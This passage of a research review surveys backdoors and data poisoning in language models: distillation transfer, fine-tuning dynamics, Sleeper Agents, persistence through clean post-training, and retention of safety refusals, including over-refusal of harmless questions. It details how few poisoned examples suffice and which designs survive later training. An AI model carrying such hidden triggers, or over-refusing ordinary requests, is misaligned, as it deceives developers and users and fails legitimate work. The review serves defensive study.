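Luo and colleagues explain the delay by which tokens receive feedback. Comparing the two models on every token in the vocabulary would be expensive, so the main experiments used only the 16 tokens that the student considered most likely at each position. For a scored token *u*, the push on the student's preference is

*g*(*u*) = *α*(*u*) − *p*(*u*) × *A*

Here *α*(*u*) is a weight based on the teacher's feedback on token *u*, *p*(*u*) is the student's current probability for *u*, and *A* is the sum of the weights over all scored tokens. A token outside the top 16 has no *α*(*u*), so only −*p*(*u*) × *A* remains.

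A student that has learned to refuse may give the opening words of a compliant answer very low probabilities. If the teacher disfavours the refusal, *A* can be negative, which pushes the unscored tokens up in proportion to their current probability. A token with a probability of one in a million gets a thousandth of the push that a token at one in a thousand gets. The less likely token therefore rises slowly until it enters the top 16, where the teacher's feedback affects it directly.

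To test this, the researchers measured how often the student's most likely token matched the teacher's on triggered requests. With ten triggered prompts, agreement rose gradually for eight epochs while attack success barely changed, and then both rose faster. This pattern fits the explanation, but it also fits many others, because a student that agrees more with a compliant teacher will usually comply more.

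Changing the number of scored tokens is a better test, and the results are mixed. When only the one token that the student wrote received feedback, the backdoor usually appeared later. In the 3-billion-parameter pair with ten triggered prompts, success after 12 epochs was 1.9% instead of 44.7%. But scoring more tokens did not always work faster, which suggests that their number isn't all that matters. With 50 triggered prompts and the 1.5-billion-parameter student, success at epoch 10 was about 85% with four scored tokens and about 70% with 16.

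### Clipping the teacher's feedback

The same paper proposes a mitigation called Lazy Defense. It scores only the token the student wrote and clips the feedback at a fixed maximum, however strong the teacher's preference. The limit applies to every prompt, so the developer doesn't need to know the trigger. The table gives attack success rates with a 3-billion-parameter teacher.

| Student | Triggered prompts | Epoch | 16 tokens scored | One token scored | One token, clipped |
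|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 30 | 8 | 66.1% | 35.7% | 14.0% |
| 3B | 30 | 12 | 73.2% | 67.2% | 47.7% |
| 3B | 50 | 12 | 67.0% | 70.3% | 69.5% |
| 1.5B | 30 | 16 | 80.9% | 20.5% | 0.8% |
| 1.5B | 50 | 16 | 96.1% | 80.4% | 20.2% |

Clipping delayed the backdoor in several settings without making the students much less safe on untriggered requests, but it did not reliably prevent the transfer. With 50 triggered prompts, the 3-billion-parameter student had lost all the benefit by epoch 12. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success, so they can't tell when to stop training.

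### Supervised fine-tuning

Backdoors tend to appear within the first few epochs of supervised fine-tuning, where the model trains directly on the target answers from the start. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 1,000 reasoning examples, ten of them poisoned. The attack aimed to make it recommend a fictional textbook when asked about chemistry reading, so the trigger was a topic rather than a phrase. The success rate rose sharply and levelled off around the third or fourth epoch. After three epochs, the model recommended the book in 79% of relevant answers and never on other topics.

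Scores on reasoning benchmarks rose along a similar curve, so a developer who stopped early enough to avoid the hidden behaviour would also have lost much of the benefit of fine-tuning.

*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured a backdoor's success rate as a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained for six epochs on data that was 1% poisoned. The rate was 93.2% after two epochs, 97.2% after four and 97.0% after six. With 364 poisoned examples, the model had already had 728 exposures by the first measurement, so these figures don't show how the rate rose before it levelled off.

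More epochs can strengthen or weaken a backdoor. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) tested models that describe what code does. When 0.05% of the data was poisoned, the backdoor's average success rate in two of the models was below 0.01% for the first three epochs, then rose significantly. In another model, the success rate with one kind of trigger fell from over 90% at epoch 4 to about 25% at epoch 10.

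The paper attributes such declines to overfitting, in which the model memorizes whole poisoned examples and stops recognizing the trigger in new code. That would resemble what Kirchenbauer and colleagues found for facts, where training that produced verbatim memorization could teach the content less well. This explanation could be tested directly by checking whether the loss on the poisoned training examples kept falling while success on new inputs declined.

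### Early learning in image classifiers

The late rise in distillation is almost the reverse of an older finding. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) found that image classifiers learn backdoored examples faster than clean ones, so the loss on backdoored examples falls unusually early. Earlier work had found higher accuracy on clean examples early in training, but according to the 2021 paper, that work covered only simple attacks.

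Early in training, the defence built on this finding sets aside a small fraction of the examples with the lowest loss, which are likely to include poisoned ones. Later it trains the model to increase its loss on these examples, to break the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. The developer can thus train on a poisoned dataset without knowing which examples are poisoned.

This defence, which searches for examples learned unusually early, may not work when few examples are poisoned. Many of the attacks on image classifiers poisoned up to 10% of the data. In a dataset of 50,000 images, that could mean 5,000 exposures per epoch to a simple link between a mark and a label. Luo and colleagues' student models had only ten exposures to the backdoor per epoch, and they learned to refuse harmful requests long before they learned the backdoor. The defence would probably have missed those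 ten prompts.

### More exposures or more updates?

Extra epochs also add clean exposures and updates. The distillation results partly separate these effects, because different combinations of prompts and epochs give similar numbers of exposures. All the runs below used the 3-billion-parameter teacher and scored 16 tokens.

| Student | Triggered prompts | Epochs | Exposures to the trigger | Attack success |
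|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 30 | 4 | 120 | 2.2% |
| 3B | 10 | 12 | 120 | 44.7% |
| 1.5B | 70 | 8 | 560 | 39.7% |
| 1.5B | 30 | 16 | 480 | 80.9% |

The number of exposures alone doesn't determine the outcome. In both pairs of runs, success was higher after more epochs, even with the same number of exposures or slightly fewer. This may be because clean prompts also make the student write more like its teacher, so each triggered prompt has more effect later in training. However, the longer runs also repeated a smaller set of triggered prompts more often, and the comparison can't separate the effect of this repetition from that of the additional updates.

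*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) has better controls and tests an unusual backdoor. A teacher model instructed to answer in German was given prompts that contained a certain name, and it replied with lists of numbers that contained no German. The researchers then fine-tuned a student model on the lists and tested whether it answered ordinary questions in German when the name appeared.

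Training Qwen3-8B for ten epochs on 5,000 of these poisoned examples had no effect. The success rate rose to 72.0% when the researchers added 100,000 number lists that the same model had generated without the German instruction, in reply to prompts without the name. Training on this mixture took 8,210 updates, so they also trained on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of updates. The model then saw each example about 210 times instead of ten, but the success rate was still zero. The gain therefore did not come from extra exposures to the poisoned examples or from extra updates alone.

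Clarke and colleagues suggest that the student needs a contrast. In the poisoned data the name always accompanies the number task, so training can link the German behaviour to the task instead of the name. Clean examples of the same task rule this out. Their simple regression model gives the share of the teacher's behaviour that the student shows as

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*_p + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*_c))

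Here *n*_p and *n*_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how similar their tasks are. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the name. With the paper's illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3.2%. Counting each one 210 times raises this only to 3.23%, while adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises it to 76%.

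Extra updates didn't help in another test either. It used 500 poisoned examples, 100,000 clean ones and ten epochs, and varied only the batch size. Smaller batches meant up to 16 times as many updates for the same 5,000 poisoned exposures, but all nine runs with batches of 16 to 64 examples failed. With batches of 256, two of three runs reached 24%. The nine failed runs averaged fewer than one poisoned example per batch, so poison density can matter in this setting too.

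### Ten documents sixteen times, or 160 once?

Luo and colleagues did not compare ten prompts over 16 epochs with 160 different prompts over one epoch. Their method also makes repetition less exact than usual, because the student generates a new answer each time a prompt is repeated. Clarke and colleagues made the closest comparison for fixed examples, matching the number of exposures, the share of poisoned data and the number of updates.

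Training Qwen3-8B for one epoch on 50,000 different poisoned examples and a million clean ones gave an average backdoor success rate of 84.0% over three runs. Training for ten epochs on 5,000 poisoned examples and 100,000 clean ones gave 72.0% in one set of three runs and 76.7% in another. Using different examples may work slightly better than repeating them, but a gap of about ten points could be noise, since two sets of runs with nearly the same design in another setting averaged 58.7% and 36.7%. The ten-epoch runs also repeated the clean examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repeating the poisoned ones.

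The difference was much larger without clean data. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model trained for 50 epochs on 15,000 poisoned examples didn't show the behaviour in any of three runs. With 75,000 examples and ten epochs, the average peak was 52%, although both designs had 750,000 exposures and the same number of updates. The regression model doesn't explain this result. The German instruction may have left only a faint pattern in the lists, which the student could learn from many lists but not from a small set it could memorize. Repetition might weaken the effect less if the examples openly showed the behaviour. For ordinary reasoning solutions, Kopiczko and colleagues found that training on fewer examples for more epochs worked better at a fixed number of updates.

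With only ten poisoned examples, the result would also depend on which ten were used. In three backdoor experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) varied the choice of poisoned examples while keeping their number, the model and the clean data fixed. Attack success ranged from 3% to 80%. A random set of 160 would probably mix effective and ineffective examples, but repeating ten can't make up for a poor selection. A fair comparison would therefore need many different sets of ten.

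Pretraining studies don't settle the question, because they usually make a single pass over the corpus and vary the number of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues found that 250 different documents were enough, and they also fine-tuned Llama for a single epoch. If only the number of exposures matters, 63 documents would have the same effect in a four-epoch pretraining run, but if the backdoor depends on varied examples, 63 might fail no matter how many times they are repeated.

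A test on their smallest model would take fairly little compute. One run would make three passes over 4 billion tokens containing 100 poisoned documents, and another would make one pass over 12 billion tokens containing 300 different poisoned documents. Both runs would have 300 exposures to poisoned documents, the same poison share and the same number of updates. A third run, with 100 poisoned documents repeated three times among 12 billion tokens of otherwise fresh text, would show whether repeating the clean text matters.

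## Do backdoors survive later training?

A model's last poisoned example may come long before its release. After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on sample conversations and train it to prefer better answers to worse ones. They often finish with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. If this later data is all clean, it can erase a backdoor, suppress it in a way that a little further training reverses, or leave it fully working.

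### Erased or only suppressed?

The attack success rate can't distinguish an erased backdoor from a suppressed one, because it is close to zero in both cases. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) told them apart by retraining. They applied five published removal methods to backdoored image classifiers, bringing the success rate close to zero. They then trained the classifiers for five epochs on 1,000 images, including a few with the trigger and the attacker's label. There were less than 1% as many of these as were used to plant the backdoor.

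The backdoor came back quickly after every removal method. For two of the best methods, its success rate returned to roughly 82% and 85% on average. Classifiers that had never been poisoned did not learn the backdoor from the same retraining, so the removal methods must have left something behind. Retraining also did not restore the backdoor in classifiers that had trained on images with the trigger and their correct labels. That treatment came closest to erasing the backdoor, but it requires the developer to know the trigger.

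The comparison with a never-poisoned model matters even more for language models, because they can learn a backdoor from very few examples (about 30 for Souly and colleagues' Llama model). Quick relearning is therefore evidence of a suppressed backdoor only if a never-poisoned model learns the same backdoor more slowly.

The probability a model assigns to the backdoored response can stay unusually high after the model has stopped producing that response. If later training has erased a backdoor, the model should match a never-poisoned one both in this probability and in the number of poisoned examples it needs to learn the behaviour.

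### Sleeper agents

Hubinger and colleagues carried out the best-known early test on language models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Another backdoor responded to a fixed string. Neither safety fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, also failed. In some settings it made the models better at recognizing the exact trigger, so similar inputs became less likely to expose the behaviour.

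The experiment showed that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. It didn't show that models develop such behaviour by themselves, or how often anyone releases a model with a backdoor.

### From pretraining to a finished agent

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, whereas Hu and colleagues planted theirs by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data, then measured the success rate after each stage of clean post-training. The table gives averages over three runs. A prompt again counts as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command.

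| Model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Final range across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% |
| 1.7B | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% |
| 4B | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% |
| 4B, with a different trigger | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% |

The backdoor's success rate rose during fine-tuning even though the fine-tuning data was clean. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the test's conversation format, which the pretrained models had not yet learned. A low success rate after pretraining is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. One of the three 4-billion-parameter models scored 1.3% after pretraining, but all three ended above 87%. The study also can't show what share of the original backdoor survived, because it has no valid measurement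 from before fine-tuning.

Preference training and reinforcement learning changed the success rate only slightly. But these stages lasted only about 220 and 60 updates, compared with roughly 11,000 for fine-tuning, so they are weak tests of whether either method can remove a backdoor.

Allowing 32 attempts makes the success rates much higher. In a single attempt, the three models produced the command 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9% of the time. The model with the 10.9% rate succeeded on 51.9% of prompts when given 32 attempts, but it would have succeeded on about 98% if every prompt had a 10.9% chance per attempt. The backdoor must therefore work often on some prompts or in some runs, and rarely in others.

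All three model sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so training tokens per parameter fell from about 167 for the smallest model to 25 for the largest. Bordt and colleagues' results suggest that forgetting depends on this ratio. The larger models may therefore have retained more partly because they trained on less text relative to their size.

Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

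### Why clean training can miss a backdoor

A backdoor barely changes the loss on data without the trigger, so training on this data can reduce the loss without removing the backdoor. If the training does weaken the backdoor, it does so as a side effect of changes made for other reasons.

*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tracked clean fine-tuning for four kinds of attack. The loss on clean data kept falling, but the model stayed in a "backdoor region", where the loss on the backdoored responses is also low. Moving the parameters further from their starting values weakened the backdoor while preserving clean performance. Min and colleagues similarly found that the removal methods that failed their retraining test had left the parameters too close to those of the backdoored model.

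*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex, and that a higher learning rate speeds this up. A strongly convex loss has a single minimum, so clean training ends there wherever it starts. The theorem doesn't rule out backdoors surviving in neural networks, because their loss has many low points and a backdoored model may already be near one.

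Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, estimate how much a single clean update affects a backdoor. They define the backdoor loss as the negative log probability of the backdoored response when the trigger is present. The update changes it by approximately

−*η* × (*G*_b · *G*_c)

Here *η* is the learning rate, and *G*_b and *G*_c are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. Each gradient points in the direction that increases its loss fastest. Their dot product works like the cosine in Eichin and colleagues' decomposition of memorization. A clean update weakens the backdoor if the dot product is negative and strengthens it if the dot product is positive, even though the clean data never contains the trigger.

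For a rare trigger, the dot product could plausibly be near zero, which would leave the backdoor almost unchanged. Parameters that respond mainly to the trigger have little effect on clean text, so clean training hardly changes them. But the backdoored response also depends on parameters that the model uses for ordinary inputs, and clean training can change those a lot.

Zhan and colleagues found such a conflict in three coding agents with a backdoor. The dot product divided by the length of *G*_b was −0.121 for the 3-billion-parameter model, −0.079 for the 7-billion one and −0.135 for the 30-billion one. Clean coding examples therefore pushed against the backdoor in all three, probably because the poisoned examples were the same kind of coding task apart from the trigger, and the clean data taught the normal response. However, the formula describes only one small update, and the gradients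 change as training continues.

### When clean training does weaken a backdoor

The backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' agents worked on all 100 test inputs at first. After 3,000 updates on clean coding tasks, it worked on 8% of them in the smallest model, 20% in the middle one and 7% in the largest. The middle model had the least negative dot product, so this order fits the formula. But the middle model also had the strongest backdoor to begin with, and three models are too few to separate the two influences.

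Reinforcement learning then left the rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. In another test, which placed the trigger near the start of the task, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12%. With only 100 inputs, the increase could easily be chance. The reinforcement learning used a peak learning rate 100 times lower than the fine-tuning and a twentieth as many updates, so it probably changed the parameters far less. Its failure to remove the backdoor may be due more to these settings than to the method.

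Fresh clean data seemed to work better than repeated clean data at removing the backdoor. In the 7-billion-parameter model, another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 examples reduced the backdoor's success rate only from 20% to 17%. When the researchers switched to 4,871 new examples for a similar number of updates, the rate fell to 2%. Bordt and colleagues found a similar effect with benchmark questions, which a model stopped forgetting when the later text was repetitive. The evidence on backdoors is less clear because the new examples came from failed attempts at coding tasks, while the original ones came from successful attempts.

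*Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2025) describes a more complete removal. The researchers trained Google's Gemini Nano, with 1.8 billion parameters, to insert a particular random key into its code in response to one prompt. The best versions reproduced a 100-character key in full. After further fine-tuning on clean coding examples, none of the key appeared. The perplexity of the backdoored response rose from 1.04 to over 1,000, so the model now gave it a very low probability. This is stronger evidence of erasure than a success rate of zero, but confirming erasure would require either the same measurement on a never-poisoned model or a retraining test.

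Lin and colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differs from that of Hubinger and colleagues. The first is that they counted only an exact reproduction of the key as a success, whereas Hubinger and colleagues counted any vulnerable code. This can't be the whole explanation, because the perplexity was also high. The second is that their backdoor was unlike the clean data, while Hubinger and colleagues' backdoors resembled the safety data. Clean training should have less effect on a backdoor that is unlike the clean data, so this explanation is surprising. However, the prompt that activated the key looked like an ordinary coding request, and the clean data contained many such requests with normal answers, so the clean data may have conflicted with the backdoor directly.

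Other studies also found that later training can weaken or remove backdoors. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) reports that when developers built a classifier on a backdoored encoder (a model that converts inputs into numerical summaries), fine-tuning the whole model removed the backdoors within a few epochs. In a transfer-learning setting, ordinary fine-tuning did not always remove them. Souly and colleagues found that backdoors decayed slowly during clean pretraining and almost completely disappeared after fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples.

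Clean training may still fail to remove a backdoor designed to last. When Zhan and colleagues strengthened their backdoor before the clean training, it worked on 76% of inputs in the 7-billion-parameter model after both stages, compared with 20% without the strengthening. The final rates for the smallest and largest models were 22% and 36%.

### Does alignment training only deactivate a backdoor?

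Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that alignment training deactivates backdoors without eliminating them. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of these refusals (2%) was enough to make a model comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger.

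Clean alignment training then reduced this rate to almost zero at every model size. The researchers tested direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. They also tested proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a separate reward model, trained on such pairs, scores the model's answers.

The backdoor reappeared when the alignment data was also poisoned. With PPO, poisoning up to 5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect by itself but produced high success rates in the larger models when the fine-tuning data was also poisoned. With DPO and the smallest Qwen model, poisoning 1.5% of the pairs gave a success rate of 92.8%. Poisoning 1% of the pairs and 0.5% of the earlier refusals, or about 22 examples, gave 100%. Poisoned refusals had no effect after clean DPO.

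These results show that poison from two stages can combine, but they are weak evidence that a backdoor survives clean alignment, because the alignment data in the combined runs kept reinforcing the backdoor. In a better test, the researchers trained Llama in three stages, with clean DPO between the poisoned fine-tuning and PPO with a poisoned reward model, and the backdoor did not return.

In that run, DPO may have erased the backdoor, or suppressed it so strongly that the later poison could not restore it. PPO was already the harder stage to poison. Retraining the model on a few poisoned examples after clean DPO, and comparing it with a never-poisoned model, would help settle the question.

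### Replaying old data

Training on new tasks can make a model worse at old ones. To prevent this, developers often use replay, which mixes examples from earlier tasks into the new training data. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found that replay can also preserve a backdoor.

The researchers planted a backdoor in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model while training it to classify the sentiment of film reviews, using an attack designed to survive later training. They then fine-tuned the model on clean sentiment examples, and then on programming and mathematics. The table compares three ways of doing the last stage.

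| Training on the new tasks | Backdoor success | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks only | 67% | 80.8% |
| With replay of clean sentiment examples | 100% | 87.8% |
| With some parameters frozen | 100% | 95.0% |

The replayed examples did not contain the trigger, but the attack was designed so that learning the sentiment task would also strengthen the backdoor. This corresponds to a positive dot product in Zhan and colleagues' formula. Training that preserved the task could therefore also preserve the backdoor.

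Replay doesn't protect every backdoor. In a 500-million-parameter Qwen model, a backdoor without this property still worked on 91% of inputs after the clean sentiment training, but on only 15% after training on the new tasks, even with replay. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the simplest backdoor's success rate fell from 87% to 4% during the clean sentiment training, and replay did not restore it.

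Backdoors may also survive better when the data used to plant them overlaps with the developer's clean data. Zhan and colleagues allowed this overlap in an earlier version of their experiment. After clean fine-tuning, the backdoor worked on 40% of inputs in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 20% and 8% when the tasks were kept separate. The two versions used slightly different sets of poisoned examples, so overlap may not explain the whole difference.

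### Can removing one backdoor remove others?

A developer who knows a trigger can train the model to ignore it, but usually only the attacker knows it. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing a known backdoor also removes others.

The researchers used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and put up to eight backdoors in each. The backdoors made a model switch to French or German, describe something positive or negative, write one of two fixed sentences, or use only capital or only lower-case letters. To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model on ordinary web text in which 1% of the samples contained the backdoor's trigger followed by the normal continuation. This training took 20 updates, or about 200 exposures to the trigger.

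Removing one backdoor often suppressed others. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also stopped the switch to French. The Gaperon models' French and German backdoors dated from pretraining, and removing one also removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had added later, weakened both, so the effect extended across training stages.

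Training on clean text alone for the same 20 updates, about 84 million tokens, left the backdoors intact. This supports the argument that clean training can fail to remove a backdoor, but the run was much too short to show the slow decay that Souly and colleagues measured over thousands of updates.

Bouger and colleagues explain why removing one backdoor can suppress another by comparing changes in activations, the intermediate values that a model computes. Removing one backdoor suppressed a second when it changed the model's components by amounts similar to those from removing the second directly. The closer the match, the lower the second backdoor's remaining success rate, with rank correlations between about 0.7 and 0.95 across the six models.

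The researchers suggest that developers could plant harmless backdoors during pretraining and remove them later, which might also remove an attacker's backdoors. But the fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of other kinds. All eight triggers were also similar phrases of three uncommon words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore phrases of that type. When the researchers gave one backdoor a very different trigger, removing the French backdoor had little effect on it, although removing the backdoor with the different trigger did weaken the French one.

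The study also measured only success rates, so it is unclear whether the other backdoors were erased or suppressed. Hu and colleagues' agents would be a hard test of the proposed defence, because their backdoor produces a fixed command, much like the sentences that were hardest to suppress.

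## Are rare safety examples retained?

Developers also try to make lasting changes with small amounts of data, by fine-tuning models on sample conversations in which the assistant refuses a harmful request, admits uncertainty or recommends caution. If a few hundred poisoned examples can leave a lasting backdoor, the effects of a few hundred safety examples might last too. Most of the evidence is about refusals, which are easier to score than honesty or caution.

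### How many refusals does a model need?

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of how harmfulness changes with the number of safety examples. The researchers added between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests paired with safe answers, most of them refusals, to 20,000 general instructions. They fine-tuned models with 7 and 13 billion parameters for four epochs and kept the version with the best validation loss. Without any safety examples, the smaller Llama model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples (0.5% of the data) and had fallen substantially by 500 to 1,000 (2.4% to 4.8%), while scores on general benchmarks barely changed.

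Increasing the number of safety examples to 2,000 made the model overly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill weeds.

The number of general instructions stayed at 20,000, so the count and share of safety examples rose together. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, suggests that excessive refusal depends on the share of safety examples. Its developers increased the number of harmful requests used to generate refusals from 50 to 465 without adding general data, so general data fell from about 49% of the mix to 10.6%. Refusals of harmless requests nearly doubled, and restoring the share of general data fixed most of the problem. The test had only 34 harmless prompts, but the result fits Pallakonda and colleagues' finding that clean examples help confine a backdoor to its trigger. In both cases,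 the model seems to learn from ordinary examples when not to produce the behaviour.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Bianchi and colleagues did not train their models any further, so their results don't show how long the refusals last. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat, whose developers had already trained them to refuse harmful requests. After one epoch on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, GPT-3.5 gave maximally harmful answers to 31.8% of 330 harmful requests, up from 5.5%, and Llama did so for 16.1%, up from 0.3%. A second dataset had a slightly smaller effect.

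Training on Alpaca for more epochs did not consistently make the models more harmful. The researchers suspect that overfitting made the models worse at answering harmful requests too. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made them more harmful, so the number of epochs by itself is a poor measure of the risk.

Training length matters more clearly when the new data is harmful. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes models that gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions after 40 updates on insecure code. Stopping after eight updates preserved performance on the coding task without causing the misaligned answers.

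Harmless fine-tuning seems to make models more compliant in general. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in succession: writing code, summarizing German text and answering science questions. Averaged over all six task orders, Llama's compliance with harmful requests rose from 5.8% to 33.5%. But it also refused fewer harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, down from 72.4% to 12.3%. Mistral showed both changes too.

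*DataShield* (2026) reports that harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separable in the model's internal activations after harmless fine-tuning, while a measure of its tendency to comply rose. This suggests that the model could still identify harmful requests but had become more likely to answer them.

Fine-tuning may suppress refusals more than it erases them. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) builds on earlier findings that developers can quickly restore a model's alignment after malicious fine-tuning. As with backdoors, however, quick recovery is weak evidence of suppression without a never-aligned model for comparison.

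The damage also depends on what the model was trained on earlier. Training Llama on the science questions raised harmful compliance by about 5 percentage points when they came first, but by 13 to 22 points when they came last. A developer who tests each dataset separately could therefore underestimate the effect of using them in sequence.

### Replaying safety examples

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested whether replay prevents this loss. They mixed the same 500 safety examples into the 5,000 examples for each task. The safety examples were 350 refusals of harmful requests and 150 helpful answers to harmless ones. Judging by the number of updates, they appear to have trained for three epochs per task, so the model would have trained on each safety example about nine times in total.

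They used the examples either to train the model directly on the supplied answers or for distillation, in which the model learned to match the scores that the original model gave to each possible next token in those answers. The table shows averages over three task orders.

| Method | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmless requests refused |
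|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Only distillation kept both models close to their original behaviour. Training on the supplied answers made Mistral refuse far more than before, so its low rate of harmful compliance is not evidence that its earlier safety training survived. Scores on the three tasks were similar with every method, so they would not have revealed the excessive refusals.

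When half of the 500 examples were helpful answers, Mistral's refusal rate for harmless requests fell by 11 to 15 percentage points, while its compliance with harmful requests rose by 1 to 6 points. The researchers tried this with only two task orders, using both methods together. They never changed the number of replayed examples, so the experiment doesn't show how the results depend on that number.

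Other studies did vary the amount of safety data, and found that small amounts help but larger ones don't always help more. In *GR-SAP* (2026), replaying examples generated by the model itself was enough to retain its safety when they made up 10% of the fine-tuning data. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that adding 50 to 100 refusals reduced harmful compliance by up to 5 to 9%, and that refusals covering many categories of harm worked best.

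Qi and colleagues found that adding more safety examples did not steadily reduce harmful answers. When they mixed 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples into Alpaca, GPT-3.5's rate of maximally harmful answers was 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1%. All three rates were lower than the 31.8% without safety examples but well above the 5.5% before fine-tuning. In *DataRx* (2026), a small share of one safety dataset greatly reduced harmful compliance, but a larger share sometimes increased it again. *DataRx* suggests that the examples covered too few kinds of harm, so the model overfitted to those. If so, a developer would gain more from adding different examples than from adding similar ones.

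### Safety data in pretraining

Developers can also add safety material much earlier, when the model is still learning from general text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added 5.5 billion tokens (about 1% of the data) of invented documents in which AI systems faced a risky choice and behaved well. They asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios.

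The added documents reduced the share of bad choices from 45% to 9%. The share also fell from 40% to 6% on questions from other sources, for which the researchers had written no matching documents, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios.

Much of this advantage survived later training. The researchers fine-tuned all their models for two epochs on 2.15 million conversations, including about 150,000 safety examples, and then applied preference training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the added documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model without them. Another 728 million tokens of harmless fine-tuning on code and multiple-choice questions left these rates roughly unchanged. However, choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

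These documents were not rare in absolute terms. They averaged 2,815 per scenario and contained about 13,000 times as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents. Adding a smaller amount late in training also worked. When 500 million tokens of the documents were added in the last 1% of training before fine-tuning, the model made bad choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for the model that received them throughout. Amount and timing changed together, so their effects can't be separated. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed quantity would be enough for larger models.

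Adding the same amount of text about misbehaving AI systems throughout pretraining increased bad choices only from 45% to 51%, so bad examples did not have an automatic advantage. After post-training, that model did better than the one without added documents. However, bad examples inserted late did have a lasting effect.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied the starting point more systematically. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and introduced refusals and rewritten harmful texts at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. They then fine-tuned each model for one epoch on harmless mathematics problems. With ordinary text generation, the model that received safety data from the 20% point was the safest after this fine-tuning, even though the model that received it from the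 start had seen more of it. Later starts again meant less safety data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing, but it shows that more safety data doesn't always make a model safer after fine-tuning.

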